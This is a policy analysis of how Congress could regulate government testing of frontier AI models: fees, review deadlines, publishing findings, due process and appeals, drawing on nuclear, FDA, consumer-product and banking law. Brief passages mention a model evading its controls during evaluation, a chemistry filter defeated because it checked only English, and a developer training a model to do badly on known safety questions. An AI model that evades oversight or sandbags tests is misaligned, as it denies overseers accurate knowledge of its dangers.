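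Part of the excess came from the first auditing standard, which led auditors to test far more controls than necessary. The accounting board replaced it in 2007 with one that directed them to the riskiest areas. In a later SEC survey, the average annual cost for companies with an auditor's check fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. In 2010 Congress permanently excused the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check, and in 2012 it excused many newly listed ones for up to five years. The SEC widened the exemptions in 2020.

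An AI agency should therefore expect its first estimates to be wrong. Each test order would already state an estimated cost, so the agency could record the actual cost and publish the totals every year without naming companies. It should revise its methods when actual costs run well over the estimates. Exempting small companies works less well for AI than for accounting, because an error in a small company's accounts harms few investors, but a small developer's model could help someone make a weapon. If such a developer cannot afford a test, the government should pay for it.

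### Justifying new demands on existing products

Nuclear regulation limits cost more directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can generally order a change to an existing plant, known as a backfit, only after an analysis shows that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or national security and that this gain justifies the cost. The NRC can skip the cost comparison if the change is necessary for adequate protection or brings the plant into line with rules that already apply.

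The exceptions matter because the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987. That version could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, explicitly keeping costs out of decisions about adequate protection, and the court upheld it the next year.

Cost comparisons work badly for rare disasters. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC staff recommended in 2012 that American reactors of a similar type install filters on their emergency vents. Severe accidents are so improbable that the calculated benefit did not cover the cost, so the staff also relied on benefits they could not express in dollars. The commissioners declined to order the filters. An AI agency that had to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of a chemical attack would face the same difficulty with worse data,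 and a developer could use that difficulty to block any test.

Congress should therefore apply a cost test to the agency's choice of method, but not to its decision to look for a listed danger. The agency would choose the cheapest method that could answer its question. It would need a backfit analysis only to change the method during a test or to order another test of a model already on sale, and the exception for adequate protection would still apply. Protecting existing products matters less in AI than in nuclear power, because a nuclear plant runs for decades while developers may replace a model within a year.

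### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Drug companies pay the FDA to review their products, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. Congress created this system in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when the agency lacked the staff to keep up with applications. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. Companies also pay an annual fee for approved products. A small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application.

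The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period, and on 90% of priority applications within six. Acting can mean rejecting the drug or requesting more work. The agency has met most of its goals in most years. According to the Government Accountability Office, the median approval time for standard applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. If the FDA misses a date, the drug stays off the market. The agency has an incentive to meet its goals because its fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it.

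Critics worry that the FDA depends on the companies it regulates, because the fees cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Deadlines may also encourage rushed decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the finding is a reason for caution but isn't settled.

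A fee would suit AI evaluations better than an ordinary appropriation because the developers it covered could afford it and the revenue would grow with the number of models. Congress should set the fee according to the type of test, charge it regardless of the result, and send it to the agency rather than to the evaluators who write the report.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act has a deadline but relies on a different incentive. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced it with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical,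 biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy by default. In September, Gottheimer presented the bill as a way to deploy AI safely, not to stop it, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

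The 60-day maximum applies only to the review, so the model's release could be delayed longer. If the NSA recommended new filters on day 60 and the developer needed three weeks to build them, the model would come out on day 81. An interim finding by day 15 would let the developer start sooner. The developer should also be free to propose a different fix that reduces the same danger, because otherwise the "recommendations" would amount to orders about how to design the product.

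The start of the review period and the definition of "substantial modifications" matter as much as the period's length. Congress should start the period when the developer delivers a working model and a fixed list of documents, so that officials cannot postpone it by asking for more documents. Developers update their models often, and if every update triggered a new 30-day review, a company that updated a model every six weeks would have a version under review for 30 days out of every 42. A short screening test could separate updates that add dangerous capabilities from those that only make the model faster or cheaper.

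According to New Jersey 101.5, the NSA would have "full access". This would help with a difficult cyber test, but would cause delay if officials first had to move the weights to a government system and secure them. With only 30 days, testing the model on the developer's own servers would usually be faster and safer.

### What a 30-day or 60-day wait costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into an index of model capability. The median time a model has held the lead on that index is about 49 days. A 30-day wait would take up 61% of that period, and a 60-day wait would exceed it by 11 days.

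To estimate the cost of the wait, suppose that a developer has annualised revenue of $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed that level in 2025. Suppose also that leading the index adds 10% to revenue, that the model is otherwise ready to sell, and that a rival will overtake it 49 days after its planned release. The developer earns about $54.8 million a day, so each day of the lead is worth about $5.5 million.

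| | No wait | 30-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the lead | 49 | 19 | 0 |
| Extra revenue earned | $268 million | $104 million | None |
| Revenue lost | None | $164 million | $268 million |

The extension costs less than the first 30 days because only 19 days of the lead remain. Under the same assumptions, about three hours of delay would cost this developer as much as Commerce estimates the industry would spend on paperwork in a year.

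The 10% premium is a guess, and the result is proportional to it, so at 5% the 30-day wait would cost $82 million. The estimate may be too high because customers do not all switch to whichever model leads an index, and a company sometimes loses the lead to its own next model, in which case it loses little. But developers' revenues have grown quickly since 2025, and a company with twice the revenue would lose twice as much.

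The size of the loss depends most on whether the rival is also delayed. If the rival faces the same 30-day review, both releases move by 30 days and the developer keeps its 49-day lead. It earns the extra revenue later, which costs far less than losing it. The full loss occurs when the law doesn't cover the rival, for example because it is foreign or falls below the threshold, or when officials review the rival's model faster. A developer may therefore be better off with a predictable review of equal length for everyone than with one that is shorter on average but uneven.

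Developers can also do part of their own work during the review. If the last three weeks of a company's internal testing overlapped with a 30-day government review, the release would slip by nine days, at a cost of about $49 million. The evaluators would be testing a version that might still change, so the developer should have to report any changes and let them repeat the affected tests.

The same calculation supports spending more on evaluators. Two days of delay would cost this developer about $11 million, more than CAISI receives in a year. A fee of several million dollars would pay for itself if it shortened one review by a day.

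### Default clearance and agency capacity

Default clearance protects a developer from an agency that never finishes its review, but an agency with too few staff might clear models without examining them. The NSA could face this problem under the American AI Security Act. Suppose five developers each submit one new model and six substantial modifications a year. The NSA would then have 35 reviews a year, with about three under way at any time if each took 30 days and nearly six if each took 60. With ten specialists on each review, it would need between 29 and 58 people working on reviews full-time, and more in the busiest months because releases tend to cluster.

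The government may lack the money and methods to carry out compelled evaluations. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. The draft would do so, but authorisation only permits later spending, and Congress often provides less than the authorised amount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that reviewers warned that a proposed federal framework relies on certified assessors and some evaluation methods that do not exist yet. They expected the work to take several years. If a statute imposed a 30-day review deadline before then, most models would be cleared by default.

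Congress has tried both approaches with new industrial chemicals. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency intervened. Congress then required the EPA to make a decision on each chemical before production could start. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA usually missed the deadline, so refunds alone were evidently not enough to keep the agency on time.

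Drug trials still use default clearance. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its plan, unless the agency objects. The FDA can halt a trial after it has begun, which makes default clearance safer. Default clearance could work the same way for an AI model sold through the developer's own interface. The evaluators would finish their tests after release, and the developer could still add filters or withdraw the model.

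That reasoning fails for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, because the weights could not be recalled if a danger were found later. If the agency misses its deadline for such a model, the developer should not automatically be free to release it. The agency could instead ask a neutral decision-maker for a few more weeks, showing what it had already tested and why it had not finished. If it could not justify the extra time, the developer would be free to publish. This would still delay open releases more than others, but the added delay would be related to the danger they pose.

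A deadline can also pass for reasons unrelated to the model. The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the bill's initial review period. Congress should let evaluators keep working during a shutdown, and a fee would make that easier to fund. An administration that did not want to restrict a favoured company could also let the deadline pass without explanation. The agency head should therefore have to sign a public notice whenever a review lapses, stating which tests evaluators completed.

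The agency could avoid many lapses by sorting models early. It would run its screening test in the first ten days and immediately release any model that showed nothing new, leaving the full period for the rest. Merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days. The antitrust agencies can end the wait early, but they can extend it only by specifically requesting more information, which they do in a small share of cases.

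### One test for several governments

Several governments may ask a developer the same questions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only Illinois requires outside audits, and the reporting deadlines also differ. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Writing a second report takes little work, but the company's lawyers must check that the two agree, since either state could use an inconsistency against the company.

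FedScoop reported that the House discussion draft would have overridden state laws on developing frontier models but left states free to regulate models after deployment. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let a state require a tougher test. States may also act before Congress does. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, after many candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

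Overriding state law would remove the most duplication, but reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress did this before the federal system worked, there would be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system. A less drastic clause would make states accept a federal evaluation in place of their own when it covered the same model version and the same risk. A state could then order a test only for a question that the federal evaluators had not examined.

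The best international example is a system for chemical safety data that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, the other participating governments must accept its data rather than require the company to repeat the study. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The organisation has estimated that the system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

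Before governments could accept each other's AI tests, they would have to agree on what makes two tests equivalent. Each test report would need to identify the exact model by its digital fingerprint and record the access level, the tools and the number of attempts. The American and British governments jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, so they have some practice to build on. A joint test saves more time than accepting another government's report afterwards, because the developer sets up access only once.

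Recognition would also spread the developer's secrets more widely, since a foreign agency would want the evidence as well as the conclusion. The United States should send the scores and the method by default, and the full logs only if the developer agrees or the other government has accepted equivalent secrecy rules. Weapons tests will be harder to share because the questions may be classified. Officials from a close ally who hold the right clearances could instead watch the American test and take home only their own conclusions.

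## Publishing results without unfair harm

After a test, the evaluating body must decide what to tell the public. A published finding can hurt a company as badly as a government order, even when the finding is mostly wrong. In November 1959 the US health secretary announced that part of the cranberry crop contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Most cranberries were clean, but sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving, and the government later compensated growers.

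A company has few remedies after the government publishes a finding about it. Federal law bars libel suits against the government, and in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not entitle anyone to due process. Courts may also refuse to review a report that has no direct legal effect. For that reason, a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the tobacco industry could not challenge the EPA's 1993 report classifying second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. If an agency reported that a model helped novices make a nerve agent, banks and hospitals might cancel their contracts with the developer, which would have no order to appeal.

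Withholding results can harm those same customers. A hospital that lets an AI agent handle patient records needs to know if evaluators saw the model evade its controls. But publishing the prompt that defeated a chemistry filter would let anyone use it. The agency therefore has to decide separately whether to publish a finding and how much of the evidence to publish with it.

### Advance notice in consumer-product law

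The closest American precedent is section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may say about a company's product. It applies whenever the public could readily identify the manufacturer from the information. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers could usually identify the developer even if its name were left out, so a similar rule for AI would cover almost every finding.

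Under the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must normally send the company a summary of the information at least 15 days before publication and give it a reasonable opportunity to comment. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Consumer Product Safety Act. If asked, the CPSC must publish the company's comments, or a summary of them, alongside the information.

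If the company disputes the accuracy of the information and the CPSC decides to publish anyway, the agency must give the company at least five more days' notice. The company can use that time to ask a federal court to block publication, but the judge may do so only if the CPSC failed to take reasonable steps to check the information. If the CPSC finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original publication.

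The CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip the notice and comment steps if it has gone to court over an imminent hazard or has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule. Federal law sets hardly any safety rules for AI models, so an AI agency could rarely use an exception like the second, and most of its findings would have to go through the full procedure.

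### Public-records requests and the Supreme Court

The CPSC once argued that section 6(b) covered only its own announcements. Consumers Union and a health group founded by Public Citizen had requested accident reports about televisions under the Freedom of Information Act. The CPSC decided to release the reports, including those that manufacturers had marked as confidential, without following section 6(b). It reasoned that an agency vouches for what it announces but not for documents it releases on request.

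In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Section 6(b) referred to "any information", and its exceptions did not include records requests. The Court also found that Congress designed the safeguards to protect manufacturers' reputations. A vice-president of General Electric had warned lawmakers about information carrying the "apparent imprimatur of the U.S. Government", and readers may well think a released file carries it too.

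The CPSC also complained that it received nearly 8,000 records requests a year. The Court called the predicted burden speculative and said the CPSC should take its complaint to Congress. In 1981 Congress instead gave companies the right to sue and restricted the release of hazard reports that they submit about their own products. In 2008 Congress halved the two notice periods, from 30 and 10 days to 15 and 5.

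### Whether the rule delays warnings

Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that large companies use section 6(b) to delay safety information rather than to correct mistakes. The Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies made by Fisher-Price, supports that criticism. In April 2019 the CPSC and the company warned of ten deaths. Days later Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32. It had identified the product only because the CPSC had mistakenly sent it data that included manufacturers' names. Fisher-Price then recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

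The 2021 dispute over Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows that the safety exception can work, and that a company's confident denial may be unreliable. The CPSC used the exception to warn parents after a child died. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but less than three weeks later it recalled the machine and apologised for its first response.

Defenders of section 6(b) reply that it helps the CPSC learn about hazards. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a law firm's fact sheet, argues that companies report defects more readily when they need not fear misleading publicity. That is plausible, but the law already requires companies to report such defects, so the effect of section 6(b) is hard to measure separately. An AI agency would depend more on developers' goodwill, since a developer knows far more about its model than an outsider can learn in 30 days.

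The stronger defence is that officials do make damaging errors. In 1973 the CPSC listed toys made by Marlin, a small Wisconsin firm, as banned after the company had removed the hazard, and retailers cancelled orders. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland stopped the CPSC from posting a report linking a company's product to an infant's death because he found the report misleading. He also let the company sue as "Company Doe" and sealed much of the case, which an appeals court later held was wrong. Sealing a lawsuit over publication can therefore keep customers from learning about the dispute.

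These cases support separating the duty to be accurate, which an AI agency should always have, from the waiting period, which it should keep short. They do not show how often section 6(b) prevents errors or how many injuries its delays cause. A 20-day wait would use up two-thirds of a 30-day review. The agency could instead send the developer its draft findings as it completes each test, allow five working days for comments, and give two days' final notice if it rejects them.

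Congress has also allowed faster publication of unverified reports. Since 2011 the CPSC has run a public database of consumers' accident reports, which it normally posts about ten business days after sending them to the manufacturer. Companies can comment or claim that a report is materially inaccurate, and the CPSC warns readers that it does not guarantee the contents. This approach suits complaints from an AI system's users better than an agency's own test results, which people will reasonably expect the agency to have checked.

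### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves most publication to developers.

| Document | Who publishes it | Review of redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, reports on new models and annual audits (section 4) | Developer | None specified |
| Licensed evaluator's regular report (section 5) | Developer, within 30 days | By the Under Secretary, if an official asks |
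| Evaluator's supplemental report withdrawing an earlier favourable finding | Nobody is required to | None specified |
| Final emergency order (section 8) | Secretary of Commerce | None specified |

Section 4(f) lets a developer redact information to protect trade secrets, its risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the redaction. Section 5(m) allows redactions to evaluators' reports on similar grounds, plus personal privacy, but only as far as "reasonably necessary", a limit that section 4(f) omits.

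A developer could interpret the phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" too broadly. Suppose an evaluator wrote that a chemistry filter failed in 40 of 100 attempts because it checked only English text. The cause of the failures would help an attacker, so it should stay out of the public version until the developer fixes the filter. Customers would learn a great deal from the failure rate, which would be of little use to an attacker. As with trade secrecy claims, a developer should not be able to use this ground for withholding information to hide the existence or severity of a weakness.

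The gap for supplemental reports is more serious. They go only to the government and the developer, because the duty to publish in section 5(j) applies only to regular reports. The favourable report could stay on the developer's website for months after the evaluator had stopped standing by it. Developers also have a complaint, because nothing requires the evaluator to update an unfavourable report promptly after they fix the problem. A single duty to publish material corrections, whether or not they favour the developer, would solve both problems.

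### When a developer loses the redaction review

Under section 5(j), the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as overbroad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction complies with section 5(m), and may read the unredacted report in private. Customers and journalists cannot request a review. The developer has no stated right to be heard, even though it knows best what a rival could learn from the redacted passage.

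The bill does not specify what happens after an adverse decision. The developer can publish the passage, which permanently ends any trade secret in it. Or it can refuse and defend itself if the Attorney General or a state sues, but section 5(p) allows fines of up to $1 million a day for violating section 5(j). If a court counted the days from the original publication, 30 days of review alone could expose the developer to $30 million in fines.

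The developer's best option is probably to sue first under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and ask the judge to suspend the decision. The FRONTIER Act's judicial review clause covers only emergency orders, so the APA should apply. The government would probably argue that the decision is not final because only a court can impose the fine. The developer could cite *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), in which the Supreme Court let a couple challenge an order to restore a wetland before the EPA sued them. That order exposed them to penalties that accumulated daily, and an adverse redaction decision would arguably do the same to the developer.

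The sponsors could settle this in a few lines. The Under Secretary would hear the developer's reasons and decide in writing, and the passage would not have to appear until ten working days later. No fine would accrue while a judge considered a prompt challenge brought in good faith. The rest of the report would stay public, so a dispute over one paragraph could not delay warnings elsewhere in it.

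### Making a developer publish the finding

The First Amendment gives a developer little protection against a government report, because the government may express its own views. The law is different when the government makes a company speak, as the FRONTIER Act would by requiring a developer to post an evaluator's criticism on its own website.

Courts are most lenient toward laws that require factual disclosures about what a company sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Other commercial speech generally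 gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to closely fit a substantial government interest. Compelled opinions on contested subjects usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge had treated the reports as factual disclosures under *Zauderer*. The appeals court disagreed because the reports made companies take positions on politically charged questions. It held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

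AI developers now use that reasoning to challenge AI disclosure laws, so far without success. In the xAI case over training data, the judge found no sign in California's law that the state meant to influence what models say. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that he treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Transformer reports that California is arguing on appeal for a more lenient test than the one the judge applied.

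In October 2024 a federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content made with AI. He found that the label it required on users' parody videos was unduly burdensome because the text could fill the whole screen. Label size is a much smaller problem for a report on a website.

A climate ruling of 9 November 2026 is a better guide to safety reports. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, and sought to make those above $500 million report their climate-related financial risks. A divided Ninth Circuit panel let the state require figures for emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court thought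 the risk reports probably unconstitutional because they compelled "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue". The ruling is preliminary, and either side may seek further review.

An evaluator's report contains both kinds of statement. The number of times a filter failed is a fact about the developer's own product, and a court would probably let Congress require its disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that judgment looks more like the climate risk reports. The government could reply that weapons risks are less politically contested than climate policy and that its interest in public safety is stronger. That argument might succeed, but the sponsors don't need to rely on it.

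The federal appeals court in Washington suggested a safer method in a 2014 case about minerals from the Congo. The Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to state that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment, and noted that the government could compile its own list from information the companies supplied. An AI statute could similarly require developers to publish factual test results while the agency published the overall judgment under its own name. The agency would then be responsible for the accuracy of that judgment, so the statute should include duties modelled on section 6(b).

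### What a publication protocol should settle

The agency should adopt its publication rules before it has a result to defend, starting with how it reports uncertainty. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers who used a model completed a chemistry task, compared with 6 of 40 who did not. A headline could truthfully say that volunteers who used the model succeeded twice as often. But the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +33, so the model might have had no effect. The report should give the interval next to the result and explain that the study was too small to settle the question. The agency should be equally careful with reassuring results, and the statute should stop developers from advertising a test as government approval.

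The public version should include the same test conditions that foreign governments would need, and state whether the safeguards were on. Tests without safeguards show what someone who stole the model could do, which may be very different from what a paying customer could do. The agency should make that distinction in the headline and summary, because most readers will read only those.

The agency should publish the developer's reply on the same page and the same day as the finding. A limit of about 1,000 words would keep a long reply from obscuring the result. The agency could respond to factual claims in the reply but not edit them. If the developer says it has fixed the weakness, the agency should retest within a set period, perhaps 15 working days, and add the outcome to the page.

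Corrections should reach the people who saw the mistake. If officials announced a finding at a press conference, changing a line on a website would not be an equivalent retraction. The agency should issue a new announcement, notify everyone to whom it sent the original, and keep the old version online with the error marked. In an emergency, the agency could publish a finding before taking comments, with a deadline of a few days for rechecking it.

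The agency should put hazardous details in a restricted annex that lists exactly what it withheld and why. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar default would suit a bypass that a developer can block on its own servers, but not a weakness in a model whose weights are already public, because users can keep running the old version indefinitely. The agency should never release working instructions for a weapon, since no update to a model makes them harmless.

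## Giving notice, a hearing and an appeal

Even when nobody claims an emergency, a developer may need to dispute the evaluating body's decisions about whether the law covers its model, how much access it must give, whether a test was sound or whether it owes a fine. Computing records and the wording of the statute usually settle whether a model is covered, so an official can rule from written submissions within days. The neutral decision-maker who hears objections to test orders can also settle disputes over access. Judging whether a test was sound takes data and technical knowledge. Whether a developer owes a fine depends on what it did, and a jury may have to decide that.

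### How much procedure the Constitution requires

Due process protects a developer only when the government deprives it of liberty or property, and a bad test result alone may not do that. Under S. 2938, a developer could lawfully release a model after an unfavorable report, so the report alone would probably not entitle it to a hearing. Under the American AI Security Act, the same result could require the developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, which would give it a much stronger claim to a hearing. Congress can also grant a hearing where the Constitution does not require one.

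Courts decide how much procedure is due by using the balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials concluded, from medical reports, that he could work. They told him why and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

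- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards.

The justices thought the risk of error was low because doctors had used standard examinations. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and collect back pay if he won.

A contested AI test differs on both points. Evaluators have far less experience with tests of dangerous capabilities than doctors have with medical examinations, and a developer that wins after a wrongful delay usually cannot recover the sales it lost. For the example company in the discussion of delay, a 30-day wait cost about $164 million. If a one-day rerun cut the chance of a wrong finding from 10% to 5%, it would save the company about $8.2 million on average, more than the $5.5 million cost of the extra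 day. The percentages are guesses, but the example shows why a short rerun can be worthwhile even when errors are uncommon.

The government's interest is also stronger than in Eldridge's case, because customers could be using a dangerous model during the dispute and the government has test questions to protect. The balance favours a short written exchange before the finding takes effect, with access to the data and a rerun of the test. Cross-examining the evaluators would add little, and a two-hour technical meeting would be more useful, since disagreements about a score usually concern the data rather than a witness's honesty.

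### What a developer needs to check a test

Teachers in Houston had a similar problem because their school district could dismiss them over scores that a private company's software calculated from pupils' test results. The company kept its code secret, so the teachers could not verify their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial, noting that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong. He did not think the company had to reveal its code. If secret scoring denied teachers due process, the remedy was for the district to stop using it for dismissals. The case settled, and the ruling does not bind other courts. But an AI agency should expect the same reasoning if it restricts a model because of a score that nobody outside the agency can check.

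To contest a result, the developer needs to know the scoring rules, the threshold for concern, and the test conditions that a foreign government would need. The agency can supply most of this before the test, so the developer can point out a mistake while it is still easy to fix.

The raw outputs matter because evaluators often use another AI model to grade thousands of answers. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 20 are dangerous. The grader flags 18 of the dangerous answers and, by mistake, 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless ones. The agency would report that 6.7% of the answers were dangerous when the true figure was 2%. The developer could find this error by reading the flagged answers, but not from the score alone. The answer key can also be wrong. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the virology questions they examined in MMLU, a widely used set of exam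 questions, contained errors.

Error rates show whether a finding could be due to chance. Suppose a filter fails in 12 of 100 attempts and the agency's limit is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the filter may well meet the limit. If it failed in 120 of 1,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 10.1% to 14.2%, and the agency would have a sound finding that the failure rate exceeds the limit. The extra 900 attempts would cost under $1,800 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of less than $2 a run. They would need different prompts, because repeating the same 100 would mostly measure how consistently the filter handles them.

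Food and drug law provides a precedent for the rerun. When the FDA collects a sample for analysis, the owner can generally ask for part of it and have it analysed independently. An AI developer could run the contested test on the same fingerprinted version of its model while an evaluator watches. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the agency should find out why before it relies on either.

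### When disclosure would spoil the test

The agency has good reason to withhold some of this material, because a developer could train its next model on the questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new set, which suggests they had partly memorised the old one. The leading models showed little sign of this.

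A developer may want a low score on a safety test. It could train the model to refuse the known questions, or to answer them badly, without removing the underlying knowledge. The danger is greatest if the government discloses the questions and much smaller if it discloses only the statistics.

| Material | Use in a dispute | Risk of gaming | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules and threshold | Shows what counts as a failure | Low | Developer, before the test |
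| Settings, tools and model fingerprint | Shows whether the conditions were realistic | Low | Developer |
| The grader's error rates | Shows how far to trust the score | Low | Developer |
| The model's answers | Reveals grading mistakes | Medium, because answers hint at the questions | A few named staff who do not train models |
| Questions and answer key | Reveals faulty questions | High | An independent expert, plus a sample for the developer |

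The independent expert would work for the developer in the dispute but could not tell it the test questions. Courts similarly limit the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts when rivals sue each other over trade secrets. The expert should not work on model training for about a year afterwards. A developer may reasonably complain that an outsider knows its model less well than its own engineers do, so the agency should also disclose a small random sample of questions to the developer and stop using them.

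The agency will eventually run out of questions if it retires those it discloses in disputes. A set of 600, the size of Scale AI's DualChem, would last for ten disputes if the agency disclosed 60 each time. With 35 reviews a year, as in the earlier estimate of the NSA's workload, and a dispute in a third of them, the set would run out in about ten months. The agency should budget for new questions as a routine cost of hearing disputes. It should also use new questions to check a developer's claim to have fixed a weakness, because passing the old ones could mean only that the developer has blocked those prompts.

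### Evidence the government keeps classified

Some questions will be classified. The leading case on decisions that rest on classified evidence involved Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered work to stop. President Obama then required Ralls to sell the projects, and the company never saw the evidence.

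In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court said the company should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but the government did not have to disclose classified material. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by completing the purchase without first asking for a review. It heard the due process claim even though the statute bars judges from reviewing the President's decision itself. The parties settled in 2015, so no court decided whether better procedure would have changed the outcome.

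The same rule would apply if a penalty or delay for an AI developer rested on a classified benchmark. Developers can make little use of *Ralls* today, because the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 imposes no duty on them, but Congress could add a testing duty. The agency would then have to separate what it can reveal from what it cannot. For example, it might disclose that the model completed 14 of 20 attacks on simulated networks, that an earlier model completed six, and which tools both models had. The developer could reply that five of the 14 successes needed a tool its customers never receive.

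*Ralls* sets only a minimum, and a developer may need more than a bare summary to answer a technical finding. In a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as preparing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. An AI statute should require both, so each finding would need an unclassified summary and a classified annex like the one proposed for test orders. Clearances can take months, so each developer should nominate a lawyer and a technical expert when it first notifies the agency of a model. A judge could read any evidence still withheld in private, but would then hear only the government's explanation of it.

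### Appeals against bank examiners

The Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994 requires each banking agency to have an independent internal process for appealing important examination findings, to decide appeals quickly and to protect banks from retaliation. "Independent" means only that the reviewer does not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the finding.

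Few banks use the process. In 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions and received 11 formal appeals, according to its *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a proposal to reform the system. The OCC's ombudsman sided with the examiners in ten and reached a split decision in the other. The OCC also upheld its examiners in all 12 appeals over fair-lending referrals between 2017 and 2024. About 80% of 30 appeals over large shared loans failed at the first stage between 2021 and 2024.

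These figures do not show how often examiners are wrong. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those contested to a late stage. Banks may settle their best complaints informally, leaving the weak ones for appeal. But the OCC was concerned that banks thought the process unfair or feared that an appeal would damage their relationship with the regulator. It also blamed its own guidance, which did not specify whether reviewers should defer to examiners.

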